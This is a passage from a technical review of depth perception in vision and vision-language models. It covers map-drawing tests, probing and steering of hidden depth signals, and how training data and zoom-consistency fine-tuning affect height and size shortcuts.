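True-or-false answers show only which side of a threshold a judgement falls on. To measure how large the models' errors were, Dan asked them to map each scene from above. The models received the picture and the diameter of one object, and returned a position and diameter for every object. A program then shifted, rotated and uniformly scaled each map to match the true layout as closely as possible.

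The maps get most of the depth order right, but they compress depth. The ratio m measures this compression. It is a map's depth-to-width ratio divided by that of the true layout, where depth is the objects' spread along the viewing direction and width is their spread across it. An accurate map has an m of 1. If the objects really spread over 4 units in each direction and a map shows them 4 units wide and 2 deep, m is 0.5.

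Some compression would result from simply copying the picture. If a model used the column and row where each object meets the ground as its position on the map, the result would be a flattened layout with ratio c. In the medium set c is typically 0.61, and in the hard set, where the camera is lower, it is 0.30. Dan compares the models' maps with this copy by means of a constancy index:

index = ln(m/c) / ln(1/c)

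The index is 0 for a copy of the picture and 1 for an accurate map. It uses logarithms, so it measures factors rather than differences. For example, if the picture keeps a quarter of the depth and the map keeps half, the model has made one of the two doublings needed, and the index is 0.5. Opus 5.5's typical ratio in the medium set is 0.83, which gives an index of ln(0.83/0.61) / ln(1/0.61) = 0.308/0.494, or about 0.62. The reported value is 0.60 because Dan calculates the index for each scene and then takes the median.

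| Map | Ratio, medium | Index, medium | Ratio, hard | Index, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the picture | 0.61 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.61 | −0.01 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

Opus 5.5 undoes about 60 percent of the compression in both sets, even though the camera angle differs greatly between them. GPT-5.5's typical map has about the same proportions as the picture. These results are medians, and about one in eight of each model's maps in the medium set stretches depth too far.

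Gemini 3.6 Flash also seems to copy the picture in the medium set, but its result in the hard set doesn't fit that account. Dan therefore fitted the maps of each model with

m = k × c^b

where b is the share of the picture's compression that remains and k is any further shrinking of depth that is the same in every scene. A copy of the picture has k = 1 and b = 1, and an accurate map has k = 1 and b = 0. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, k is 0.78 and b is 0.42. This gives 0.78 × 0.61^0.42 = 0.63 in the medium set and 0.78 × 0.30^0.42 = 0.47 in the hard set, the same as the observed ratios.

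Gemini 3.6 Flash corrects 58 percent of the compression, nearly as much as Opus 5.5's 64 percent, but then makes every scene about a fifth too shallow. These two effects happen to cancel in the medium set. GPT-5.5 corrects only 18 percent and adds almost no further shrinking, so only its maps really stay close to the picture. Testing at a single camera angle could not have distinguished GPT-5.5 from Gemini.

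These maps can put objects in the right depth order and still contain large errors. In the hard set, the order of the objects correlates with the true order at 0.94 in GPT-5.5's maps and 0.90 in Gemini 3.6 Flash's. But the maps support the right answer on only 38 and 48 percent, respectively, of the cue-wrong "closer" items, because Dan counts an answer as wrong when the map puts two objects at nearly the same distance.

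### Partial constancy in people

People also correct for perspective only partly. In *Phenomenal Regression to the Real Object* (1931), the psychologist Robert Thouless found that what people perceive lies between the image in the eye and the real object, and he introduced the constancy index. From a figure in a 1999 study by Loomis and Philbeck, Dan estimates an index of about 0.5 for people who used one eye to judge the shapes of objects on the ground.

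Opus 5.5's 0.60 is close to that value, but the two are only loosely comparable because the people judged shapes in real scenes, while the models returned coordinates for rendered pictures. Dan did not collect human judgements of the rendered pictures.

### Do the compressed maps explain the wrong answers?

Compressing depth narrows any gap that runs away from the camera, so it could cause the "fits" errors. In one scene, a yellow ball 1.67 units wide fits through a gap of 2.10 units, although the ball spans 164 pixels in the image and the gap spans 16. All three models drew the gap narrower than the ball and answered that the ball would not fit.

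To test this explanation, Dan gave each model its own map as text. The models answered exactly as a program reading the map would. Stretching the maps in depth, by a factor estimated from other scenes, then reduced the "fits" gaps by 10 to 17 points. Uniform compression of depth can therefore explain some, but not all, of the errors in the maps.

The link to the answers the models give from the picture is much weaker. A model's map and its direct answer agree on 70 to 75 percent of the statements overall. On the cue-wrong "fits" items, whether the map is right barely predicts whether the answer is right, with correlations between −0.18 and 0.23. If a model answered from the same layout it draws, its map and its answer should tend to be wrong on the same items. The compression in the maps may therefore be a second effect of relying on the picture rather than the cause of the wrong answers.

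## Is correct depth present inside a network, and do its answers use it?

A network that gets depth wrong may have failed to work out which object is closer, or it may represent the right order internally but answer from another cue. Researchers can't distinguish these failures from the answers alone, so they also examine the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer. Zou and Marttinen could read the right depth order from these numbers in Qwen3-VL-8B for 99.0 percent of rendered scenes where height misleads, although the model answered only 42.8 percent of them correctly. Strengthening this internal depth signal corrects many answers in some models and few or none in others. The signal comes from the picture, but experiments so far don't show that it reflects the camera and the layout of the scene rather than other picture cues.

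### How a probe works

Most recent vision networks cut a picture into small patches and compute a list of numbers, the hidden state, for each patch. Every layer of the network turns these lists into new ones. To train a probe, the small model that estimates a known quantity from a frozen network, a researcher collects hidden states for pictures with known depths, fits the probe to some of them and tests it on the rest. For depth order, a linear probe has the form

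p(A is closer) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of numbers, w holds one weight for each of them, b is a constant and σ converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1.

If the probe predicts depth well, a weighted sum of the hidden states can recover depth. But the researcher fitted the weights using the true depths, and the network's later layers may compute nothing like that sum. Suppose one of several thousand numbers in the hidden states happens to rise with an object's haziness. In foggy scenes, a probe can estimate distance from that number even if the number has no effect on any later layer.

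Several controls help researchers interpret a probe's high accuracy. Fitting the probe to shuffled labels shows how accurate it can be when the labels are unrelated to the pictures. Fitting the same probe to simple measurements of the picture, such as each object's row and width in pixels, shows how much of that accuracy is possible without the network. Replacing the picture while keeping the question shows whether the accuracy depends on the picture. Researchers test whether the direction the probe uses affects the network's answer by changing the hidden states along that direction.

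The choice of probe also affects the result. A linear probe can miss depth that the network stores in a more complicated form. A flexible probe trained on many depth maps can give a false positive, because it can learn on its own to estimate depth from features that describe only edges and object types.

### Depth and surface orientation in vision encoders

El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, trained flexible probes on frozen encoders that had learned different tasks, such as classifying pictures, matching them to captions or generating them. The probes combined features from several layers to estimate depth and surface orientation at every pixel in images of NYUv2 rooms and single objects. Features from DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled pictures, gave the best estimates, capturing details such as chair legs. The image generator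 Stable Diffusion was a close second.

Probes could recover only blurry depth maps from CLIP, which matches pictures to captions, and MAE, which learns by filling in missing patches. El Banani and colleagues attribute these maps to rough rules, such as treating floor pixels as close. A probe can learn that rule from the rooms it is trained on with little help from the encoder, so part of every encoder's score on rooms may come from a height shortcut in the probe. Fewer such rules work for single objects in varied poses. CLIP's surface orientations looked blurry but roughly right in rooms, and were clearly wrong for objects.

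A surface's orientation follows from how its depth changes across the image, so if an encoder's features described one consistent surface, errors in depth and orientation should often coincide. For DINOv2 on NYUv2, the two errors correlated at only 0.37 across images and 0.13 across pixels. El Banani and colleagues attribute this to the two tasks relying on different visual cues. The test is imperfect, because an estimate can place a whole wall too far away and still get its orientation right.

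Danier and colleagues probed 20 vision models for the depth cues themselves, using six tasks: locate the horizon, locate the main vanishing point, match shadows to objects, tell whether an object is partly hidden, pick which of two objects is larger in real life, and use texture gradients to pick the nearer of two regions on a surface. The depth network Depth Anything V2 did best overall. DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion were also in the top five, although neither was trained on depth. No model excelled at all six tasks. Recent models trained on single images were weak on texture gradients, and models trained on several views of a scene did better.

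Models that did well on the cue tasks also supported more accurate depth estimates. This fits the idea that depth estimates build on these cues, but features that are better overall could also raise both scores. Fine-tuning on the cue tasks is a more direct test, and it improved depth estimation, although these tasks supply far less depth information than full depth maps.

A probe can also solve some of the tasks without the cue they are meant to test. For example, it could pick the larger of a car and a pedestrian by recognising them, without using their distances. And a network whose features reveal the horizon may still estimate depth without using it. Van Dijk and de Croon test more directly whether a network uses the horizon, with their shifted crops.

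### Matching views and taking another viewpoint

El Banani and colleagues also tested whether an encoder gives the same point similar features in two photographs taken from different places. They matched the features directly, without training a probe. Most encoders matched points well after a small change of viewpoint and badly after a large one. Stable Diffusion and the segmentation network SAM went from among the best at the smallest changes to the worst at the largest. Stable Diffusion's matches on chairs suggest that it gets worse because it combines the kind of part with its place in the picture. It can match the leg on the right in one view to the leg on the right in another, even when they are different legs.

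El Banani and colleagues conclude that the encoders are not consistent in three dimensions. However, a point's distance from the camera changes with the viewpoint. If a chair leg is 2 metres from one camera and 4 metres from the other, an encoder that represented both distances perfectly would give the leg different features in the two photographs, which could make matching harder. The matching failure is therefore evidence against a single model of the object that holds from every side, but weaker evidence about geometry within one picture. El Banani and colleagues themselves suggest that the encoders may have learned separate representations for separate views.

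*The 3D-PC* (Linsley, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that requires knowing more of the layout within one picture. The researchers placed a green camera and a red ball in 3D reconstructions of real scenes. One task was to tell which is closer to the viewer, and the other was to tell whether the ball is visible from the green camera. Depth order isn't enough for the second task. If the green camera is 4 metres from the viewer, a box 5 metres and the ball 6 metres, the box may block the green camera's view of the ball or stand half a metre to one side of the line between them.

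People saw each picture for three seconds and got 74.7 percent of the depth-order questions and 86.8 percent of the visibility questions right. Linsley and colleagues tested 327 networks on the same 94 pictures, most of them with linear probes on the features just before the output. On depth order, 15 networks fell within the margin of error of the human score and three did better. On visibility, the best network reached only 53.8 percent. The commercial models GPT-4, Gemini and Claude 3 scored between 50 and 52 percent, but these are several generations old.

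Features near the output may have lost the detail that the visibility task needs, so Linsley and colleagues also retrained whole networks on that task. Several then did as well as people or better. In another test, the viewer's camera and the central object stayed in place while the green camera and the ball moved, so the line between them was sometimes clear and sometimes blocked. The retrained networks fell back to chance, while three people averaged 87 percent.

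Maps of the most influential pixels show that one retrained network located the green camera and the ball. Linsley and colleagues conclude that the networks used the two objects' sizes and positions in the picture instead of estimating the line of sight. A rule based on those cues would fail on new arrangements, as the networks did, but that failure alone doesn't show which features they used.

### Right depth order behind wrong answers

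Zou and Marttinen use a linear probe to read depth order from a vision-language model. They average the hidden states of the patches covering each object, subtract one average from the other, and fit the probe to the difference. For rendered scenes, they fit it on the decorrelated condition, where a probe that used only size or height would score about 50 percent.

The probe for Qwen3-VL-8B was right more than 97 percent of the time at every layer of the language model on the rendered scenes, and 83 to 92 percent of the time on photographs, depending on the layer. Zou and Marttinen then replaced each picture with a plain grey one or a different picture, while keeping the question, the depth direction and the chosen patches. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which the internal signal still pointed to the closer object.

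| Test pictures | Original picture | Grey picture | Different picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered, size misleads | 99 | 52 | 49 |
| Rendered, height misleads | 99 | 63 | 49 |
| Photographs, size misleads | 84 | 51 | 58 |
| Photographs, height misleads | 83 | 40 | 40 |

The signal clearly depends on the picture. On photographs where height misleads, the scores of 40 percent on 144 pairs are slightly lower than guessing would likely produce. Both replacements keep the position of each object's patches, so the signal may depend on position and favour the lower object when the picture gives no usable evidence.

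Knowledge of object categories, for example that cups are usually closer than sofas, doesn't explain the result either. On photographs, the probe did as well with category combinations that were absent from its training pictures (84.4 percent) as it did overall (84.5 percent).

These controls don't rule out other picture cues. The rendered rooms contain haze that thickens with distance, so the probe could be responding to how faded each object looks. Fading is a valid sign of depth in these rooms, but using it doesn't require knowing the camera's position or the room's layout. The depth signal is less accurate on photographs, which have no added haze. A stronger test of geometry would fit the probe on pictures from one camera, then apply it to pictures taken after a known change in camera height or focal length.

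The point at which depth becomes readable differs between models. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe's accuracy was 74.0 percent on the vision encoder's output and 99.7 percent after the model converted that output into input for the language model. In Gemma-4-12B, accuracy was 66.0 percent on the language model's input and approached 100 percent after the language model's first layer. The depth information may have been present earlier in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

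Zou and Marttinen also probed the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. In rendered scenes, a probe could hardly predict from this state which object was closer, but another could predict the correct option letter with up to 91.3 percent accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B. On photographs, this accuracy peaked at 75.3 percent. Information about the correct answer therefore reaches this position as an option letter rather than as the identity of the closer object.

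### Strengthening the depth signal

To find out whether the answer responds to this signal, Zou and Marttinen changed the hidden states in the middle of a run:

1. At one chosen layer, they average the hidden states of each object's patches, c_A and c_B, and take the difference d = c_A − c_B.
2. They measure how far d extends along the probe's depth direction v, which gives z = v · d. A positive z means that A appears closer, and a negative z that B does.
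3. If z is positive, they add a fixed amount of v to every patch of A and subtract the same amount from every patch of B. If z is negative, they do the reverse.
4. The remaining layers run as usual and produce the answer.

The amount in the third step is α times m, where m is the average length of the hidden states at that layer. If the two objects share no patches, the edit changes z to

z + 2αm × (sign of z)

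For example, with α = 1 and m = 50, a z of 3 becomes 103 and a z of −3 becomes −103. The edit strengthens the order the signal already indicates, right or wrong, and never uses the test picture's true depth. The only outside information about depth is in v, which was fitted on other pictures. For photographs, the labels for that fit came from the depth network Depth Anything 3.

On rendered scenes with misleading height, the edit raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 42.8 to 71.4 percent. The next table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for this model and five others.

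| Model | Rendered, height misleads | Rendered, size misleads | Photographs, height misleads | Photographs, size misleads | Photographs, both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +28.6 | +40.6 | +5.6 | +1.4 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +39.4 | +50.4 | +8.3 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | +39.6 | +41.6 | +15.3 | +12.0 | −1.0 |
| InternVL3-38B | +8.0 | +5.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | +3.6 | +8.6 | −1.4 | −7.7 | −6.8 |
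| Gemma-4-31B | +10.2 | +20.8 | −5.6 | −6.7 | −8.9 |

For Gemma-4, the falls on photographs with misleading size are larger than chance would explain, but those on photographs with misleading height could be due to chance. In Gemma-4-12B, most new errors on photographs where both cues are right occurred even though z had pointed to the closer object, so a wrong signal is not the main reason for the harm. In Qwen3-VL-8B, most new errors arose because z was wrong and the edit strengthened the mistake. The same kind of readable signal can therefore affect different models' answers quite differently.

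The direction and location of the edit both matter. In Qwen3-VL-8B, edits along random directions left accuracy on rendered scenes with misleading height at 41.5 percent, and adding v at the answer position instead of at the two objects raised it only to 47.6 percent. Reversing the edit moved the answers the other way. So the later layers respond to a difference between the objects along v.

Whether the model normally relies on this difference is less clear. With α = 1, the edit adds a vector as long as an average hidden state, a large change that may never occur in ordinary processing. The unedited answers are better evidence. On rendered scenes, the model's preference between the two options varied only weakly with z. On photographs, the preference followed z, so either the model uses the signal there or its answers and the signal depend on the same cues.

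The edit does not improve accuracy on every benchmark, even when the depth direction is refitted for each one, as Zou and Marttinen did. It lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on CV-Bench's depth questions from 95.7 to 93.5 percent and hardly changed accuracy on a mixture of SpatialTunnel pictures.

### Do height and distance share a direction?

A depth signal could also be hard to use because it overlaps with the signal for height in the image. Min and colleagues looked for this overlap by asking about the same picture twice with the objects swapped, for example whether A is farther than B and then whether B is farther than A. They subtracted the hidden state at the end of the first question from the one at the end of the second, which removes much of what the two states share and leaves the effect of reversing the relation. They then averaged these differences over many pictures to get one direction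 for each of "above", "below", "far" and "close".

Their entanglement index compares these directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions:

index = ¼ [cos(above, far) + cos(below, close) − cos(above, close) − cos(below, far)]

If "above" and "below" are exact opposites, and so are "far" and "close", the index is the cosine of the angle between "above" and "far". An index of 0.5 then corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. A second measure, distance coherence, is the average cosine between the differences from separate pictures, after reversing the differences for "close". It is high if the model represents "farther" similarly across pictures.

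The table gives both measures beside each model's accuracy on the EmbSpatial-Bench questions where height misleads. Three of the models appear twice, before and after further training on two million spatial examples.

| Model | Distance coherence | Entanglement index | Accuracy when height misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 0.075 | 0.279 | 34.9% |
| Molmo-7B, retrained | 0.112 | 0.474 | 39.5% |
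| NVILA-Lite-2B | 0.052 | 0.539 | 27.1% |
| NVILA-Lite-2B, retrained | 0.104 | 0.550 | 41.1% |
| RoboRefer-2B | 0.182 | 0.362 | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.043 | 0.457 | 32.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, retrained | 0.052 | 0.472 | 24.0% |

RoboRefer has the same base as NVILA-Lite-2B but was trained on more than 20 million examples, some with depth images. It has the highest coherence in the table and a fairly low index, a combination that Min and colleagues associate with robust spatial reasoning. A low index alone does not reliably indicate accuracy. Molmo-7B has the lowest index but is much less accurate than RoboRefer, and retraining Molmo-7B raised both its index and its accuracy.

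Coherence, measured in SpatialTunnel, predicts accuracy better. It has a correlation of 0.76 with accuracy under misleading height on EmbSpatial-Bench and 0.80 on CV-Bench. But many of the models compared are versions of the same three, so they are not independent cases. No one tested whether directly changing a model's coherence or entanglement changes its answers, so the correlation may exist because better training improves both coherence and accuracy.

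The photographs could also account for part of the overlap. Min and colleagues measured the index on EmbSpatial-Bench, where the farther object usually appears higher. If a model correctly registered both relations whenever it compared two objects, the differences for "far" would often contain a component for "above", and the index would be positive even if the model never confused the two. Measuring the index on pictures in which height and distance are unrelated would avoid this problem.

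### How much can picture measurements explain?

Dan tested whether the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-4B and 8B contain more than one could work out from simple measurements of the picture. Linear probes estimated the ground positions of 7,002 objects in the CueClash scenes, either from hidden states or from exact pixel measurements. The table gives the results for the 4B model. R² is the share of the variation in depth that the estimates explain, and an accurate layout has a depth-to-width ratio of 1. The last column gives each source's percentage accuracy on true-or-false statements.

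| Source | R² for depth | Depth-to-width ratio | Statements right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on hidden states | 0.93 | 1.01 | 80.2% |
| Linear probe on pixel measurements | 0.87 | 1.00 | 87.8% |
| Decision trees on pixel measurements | 0.95 | – | – |
| Map drawn by the model | – | 0.25 | 31.5% |
| Model's own answers | – | – | 61.8% |

Maps decoded from the hidden states are far better than the ones the model draws. But pixel measurements give nearly the same result, so this doesn't show that the model has worked out the layout. All the objects stand on a flat plane, so their distance follows from the position formula. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, which can only approximate that curved relation, while decision trees can follow it closely. The hidden states could therefore do better than pixel measurements under a linear probe merely by storing position in a form that suits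 a weighted sum.

A probe fitted to true positions learns to remove any regular compression, as the probe on pixel measurements did, so the ratio of 1.01 is not evidence of an accurate internal map either. The model was not trained in this way to draw maps.

Some information about the right answer also reaches the end of the prompt. On statements where the picture cue is wrong, excluding those about which object is closer, a probe at the answer position recovered the truth 65.8 percent of the time, while the model answered 51.0 percent correctly. Decision trees given only pixel measurements reached 65.2 percent. The model therefore makes poor use of evidence in the picture, but these results don't show that it converted that evidence into a three-dimensional scene.

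Dan then swapped the depths of two objects within the hidden states, leaving the picture unchanged. If the model's answers to "closer" statements relied heavily on these values, the swap should often have reversed them. At layer 12, even a swap at four times its natural size reversed only 6.7 to 8.8 percent of the answers, compared with 2.1 to 2.9 percent for random edits. By layer 20 the swap had no effect, perhaps because the relevant information had already moved to the words of the question.

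These effects are much weaker than those Zou and Marttinen found, even for the same model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The studies used different scenes, questions and edit sizes, so the difference in results doesn't show that either is wrong. In Dan's scenes, an object's depth varies with its height in the picture, so the swap may have changed the model's representation of height rather than distance. Zou and Marttinen removed that link but left haze as an uncontrolled cue.

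### Answers that do not need the picture

A model can have a good probe score and a successful edit even when its answers don't depend on the picture. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Decodable Is Not Grounded* with questions about where one object lies relative to another from the camera's perspective. The table gives Qwen2.5-VL-7B's percentage accuracy when choosing between two opposite relations.

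| Relation | Linear probe | Answers, real picture | Answers, grey picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9 | 82.4 | 49.4 |
| Above or below | 94.1 | 58.5 | 59.6 |
| In front or behind | 77.2 | 31.4 | 45.1 |

The probe did best on "above or below", the one relation for which removing the picture made no difference to the answers. When Liao and colleagues amplified the internal signal for this relation, accuracy rose by 21 points, from about 59 to 79 percent. The same edit raised accuracy by 19 points with a grey picture, so it had strengthened a tendency that did not depend on the picture, rather than getting the model to use knowledge it had not been using.

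Liao and colleagues attribute the high probe score to the model's preference for answering "above", but a constant preference could not separate the two relations at 94 percent. The probe must also use something that varies between questions, such as the names of the objects (a lamp is usually above a table) or the picture itself. To find out which, one has to replace the picture for both the probe and the model's answers, as Zou and Marttinen did.

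On "in front or behind" questions, the model scored below chance with the picture and close to chance without it, so something in the picture led it to the wrong answer. Changing the wording to "closer" and "farther" didn't help. But on another benchmark, 3DSRBench, the same model used the picture and was mostly correct when asked which object was closer to the camera. Liao and colleagues suggest that the model learned a convention for front and behind that conflicts with the first benchmark's. If so, a model that gets the depth order right 69 percent of the time could score 31 percent.

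A result from Qwen3-VL-8B fits this explanation. Rotating the model's internal signal for front and behind by about 180 degrees raised its accuracy from 21 to 77 percent. Reversing every answer would have given 79 percent, so the rotation may not have improved the model's judgement of depth at all.

The warning applies less to Zou and Marttinen's experiment. Their depth signal sets the direction of their edit, and that signal fell towards chance or below when the picture changed. With a grey picture, the edit would push towards the wrong object in 37 percent of the rendered scenes where height is a misleading cue, up from 1 percent without that change.

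Blanking the picture cannot detect a shortcut that uses the picture. A model that always calls the lower object closer needs the picture as much as one that recovers the layout, and neither can do better than guess without it. The correct answers on 3DSRBench show that the model used the picture, but it may have used only how high each object appears in it.

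## Do the shortcuts come from the architecture or from the training?

Training has a clearer influence than architecture. Researchers have made the same network rely more or less on a shortcut by changing only its training examples. Controlled comparisons of architectures are rarer, and the most informative ones test different ways of feeding camera data into a network.

Van Dijk and de Croon raised the question when their four driving networks corrected only partly for the camera's pitch and roll. They left two explanations open. The training images varied little in camera position, so the networks may have had little need to learn the full correction. Alternatively, convolutional networks, the type they tested, may have some property that makes that correction hard to learn.

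### What would separate the two causes

A convolutional network passes small filters over the picture, so it combines distant parts only gradually, layer by layer. The wheels of a nearby car can be far below the horizon in the image, so such a network might more easily learn which rows usually go with which distances than measure the gap between the wheels and the horizon. A transformer, the other common type, can combine information from all patches of the picture in the first layer. But it usually also receives each patch's position, so it could learn the same rule about rows.

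Two experiments would help to separate the effects of architecture and training. The first would train a convolutional network and a transformer on identical pictures and test both with shifted crops. If both corrected for about 70 percent of the shift, the architecture would matter little. The second would train one network twice, once with little variation in camera pitch and once with more. If MonoDepth's slope of 0.71 is the best compromise for its training data, it should equal s² / (s² + e²), where s is the spread of the horizon's position and e is the network's error in reading it. Doubling s while e stayed the same should then raise the slope to 0.91. If the slope stayed near 0.7, the architecture would be the more likely cause.

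### Evidence on architecture

Van Dijk and de Croon ran neither experiment. Kubota and Fukiage came closest to the first. They found that changing the training set affected how human-like a network's errors were, while changing the architecture made little difference. However, similarity to human errors doesn't show which cues a network uses.

Networks that use transformers can use shortcuts too. The smallest version of Depth Anything V2, which uses a transformer, responds to a digital zoom almost exactly as if the camera had moved closer. This doesn't rule out an effect of convolution, because Depth Anything V2 and the older driving networks also learned from different pictures.

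Making a network larger doesn't reliably help either. On the same 151 images, Noor and Arifin measured zoom exponents α of 0.37, 0.37 and 0.35 for the small, medium and large versions of MoGe-2, although the largest has more than nine times as many parameters as the smallest. For UniDepthV2, α fell from 0.35 to 0.23 between the smallest and largest versions.

Designing the network to use camera settings has a larger effect. All three versions of the network in *GVDepth* learned from the same KITTI images, but the two that used camera settings were more accurate than the plain one on every other dataset. Architecture in this sense matters, but the better versions also received information that the plain one lacked. The comparison doesn't show whether the plain version could have learned to estimate the camera settings from more varied pictures.

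### More examples of the same kind

Min and colleagues tested the effect of more data by fine-tuning three vision-language models on 80,000 to 2 million examples from the same five collections of spatial questions. The table gives the shortcut gap for height in percentage points.

| Model and benchmark | No extra training | 80,000 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVILA-Lite-2B, CV-Bench | 34.4 | 20.8 | 22.8 | 16.9 | 3.4 |
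| NVILA-Lite-2B, EmbSpatial-Bench | 21.9 | 42.2 | 27.0 | 24.4 | 19.6 |
| Molmo-7B, CV-Bench | 17.7 | 23.3 | 32.6 | 17.9 | 18.3 |
| Molmo-7B, EmbSpatial-Bench | 28.6 | 31.1 | 35.6 | 31.1 | 25.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, CV-Bench | 20.1 | 9.7 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, EmbSpatial-Bench | 22.1 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 29.4 | 36.9 |

NVILA-Lite-2B did improve on CV-Bench. It answered 61 of the 65 misleading questions correctly, up from 26, and it also improved on the questions where height helps. But on EmbSpatial-Bench, the same training reduced its gap by only 2.3 points, after nearly doubling it at 80,000 examples.

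Qwen2.5-VL-3B's gap on CV-Bench shrank because the model got worse at the easier questions. Its accuracy fell from 75.5 to 62.0 percent on questions where height helps and from 55.4 to 53.8 percent on questions where it misleads. On EmbSpatial-Bench, the overall drop on the 129 misleading questions could by itself be due to chance, but accuracy on them fell at every step.

More data of the same kind adds exceptions to the height rule without making them a larger share of the examples. If height misleads in a tenth of the questions, a set of 80,000 contains 8,000 exceptions and a set of 2 million contains 200,000. The larger set gives a model more opportunity to learn what distinguishes the exceptions. But a model that always follows height is right 90 percent of the time on either set, so abandoning the shortcut can raise its accuracy by at most 10 percentage points in both cases.

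Results from the SpatialTunnel corridor suggest that a model may learn the shortcut first and the exceptions later. NVILA-Lite-2B scored near chance before the extra training. After 400,000 examples, it scored 97.1 percent when height was a correct cue and 60.7 percent when it was a misleading one. After 2 million, the scores were 99.8 and 95.5 percent. The gap between the two scores also widened and then narrowed for Molmo-7B, but Qwen2.5-VL-3B still had a gap of 34.6 points at the end.

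The last step, from 800,000 to 2 million examples, changed the mix of data as well as the amount. Until then, each collection had supplied a fifth of the examples. The share from SPAR-7M, which contains questions about indoor 3D scenes, then rose to 30 percent, while the share from SAT, which uses simulated apartments, fell to 9 percent. NVILA-Lite-2B's largest gain on the misleading CV-Bench questions came at this step, so the amount of data may not be the only cause.

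Training that reduces one shortcut can also leave another in place. In the version of SpatialTunnel that varies object size, NVILA-Lite-2B's average probability of a correct answer after extra training on 2 million examples was 89.5 percent when the farther object was much smaller and 68.9 percent when it was much larger. Before that training, the difference was about 4 points, but the model was close to guessing. The training may have introduced the size shortcut, or it may have made the model accurate enough for an existing one to show.

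RoboRefer, which was trained on much more data, had a size difference of only 6 points. It was also far more accurate on the misleading questions in EmbSpatial-Bench. But it scored 87.0 percent on the questions where height helps, so its gap was still 27.3 points, larger than NVILA-Lite-2B's after 2 million examples. Richer training can therefore make a model much better on misleading pictures even though it still does better on ordinary ones.

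The gains also carried over poorly to another benchmark. On the relative-depth questions of BLINK, a set of visual tests, NVILA-Lite-2B improved from 64.5 to 70.2 percent after training on 2 million examples, while Molmo-7B fell from 78.2 to 71.0 and Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 68.6 to 53.2. There are only 124 relative-depth questions, so the two smaller changes could be due to chance.

The three models responded differently to the same examples, so what a model is like before it sees the examples affects how it responds. But the models differ in size, earlier training data and architecture, and the series cannot show which of these caused the different responses.

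### Pictures from more cameras

Adding variation responds more directly to the explanation van Dijk and de Croon proposed. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern on the driving collection DDAD as on DIODE when they used the two matched sets of rendered images for *FoundationGeo*. The estimated depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth for 69.6 percent of points without the extra images, 71.7 percent with extra images at one focal length, and 74.7 percent with extra images at many focal lengths.

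The varied set contains about 23,700 images from seven scenes, roughly 0.2 percent of the 10.2 million images in the training collection. Adding it to the training data of another network, MoGe-2, raised the average share over seven collections from 76.8 to 79.0 percent. A small amount of data can help if it fills a gap in the range of cameras.

The version with one focal length also fills part of the gap in the original training data, so it is not a neutral baseline. Its focal length of 1,320 pixels is in the range that was rare in that data and common in DIODE and DDAD. This may be why it helped on those two collections while slightly lowering the average.

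These results concern accuracy and don't show that the network now estimates the lens from the picture. It could instead have learned that scenes resembling those in DIODE tend to be farther away than it used to estimate. Running the zoom test on the versions trained with one and with many focal lengths would distinguish the two explanations. Explaining the driving networks' errors would require a similar pair of training sets with different camera heights and pitches.

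Training on several views of a scene could also encourage geometric inference, because nearby points shift more than distant ones when the camera moves. The available comparisons don't isolate this effect. VGGT and Depth Anything 3 can both process several views together, but when Noor and Arifin gave them single zoomed pictures, VGGT's focal estimates followed the zoom much more closely. The exponent β, ideally 1, was 0.81 for VGGT and 0.37 for the large version of Depth Anything 3. Multi-view training thus doesn't guarantee a good camera estimate. Measuring its contribution would require training the same network on the same pictures one at a time.

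### Training for consistency under zoom

Another remedy changes what the training rewards. Noor and Arifin fine-tuned the smallest Depth Anything V2 on photographs without measured depths, using a frozen copy of the original network as the reference. With D for the depth from the network in training and D₀ for the depth from the frozen copy, the training minimises

|log D(zoomed) − log D₀(original)| + |log D(original) − log D₀(original)|

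averaged over matching points. If the frozen copy places a wall at 10 metres in the original photograph, the first term trains the new network to return 10 metres after a zoom as well. The second term discourages it from changing its estimates on the original.

This training lowered α from about 1 to 0.18 on KITTI and 0.12 on NYUv2, but on KITTI this was largely because the network learned a new shortcut. Digital zoom removes fine detail, so the network could recognise a zoomed picture by its blur. When Noor and Arifin blurred ordinary KITTI photographs without changing the view, the network's depth estimates changed by 29.6 percent, compared with 1.1 percent before this training.

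They removed most of this shortcut with a third term, which requires a blurred photograph to keep the depth of the sharp original:

|log D(blurred) − log D₀(original)|

Blur varies independently of the zoom, so it no longer indicates how much a picture has been enlarged. In the table comparing the versions, "error" means the average error on unzoomed photographs, as a percentage of true distance. None of the versions was trained on DIODE.

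| Training | α, KITTI | α, NYUv2 | Depth change from blur, KITTI | Error, KITTI | Error, DIODE outdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.03 | 0.98 | 1.1% | 13.8% | 73.1% |
| Blur consistency only | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.2% | 16.0% | 80.2% |
| Zoom consistency only | 0.18 | 0.12 | 29.6% | 15.6% | 87.7% |
| Zoom and blur consistency | 0.05 | 0.07 | 4.9% | 17.5% | 100.0% |

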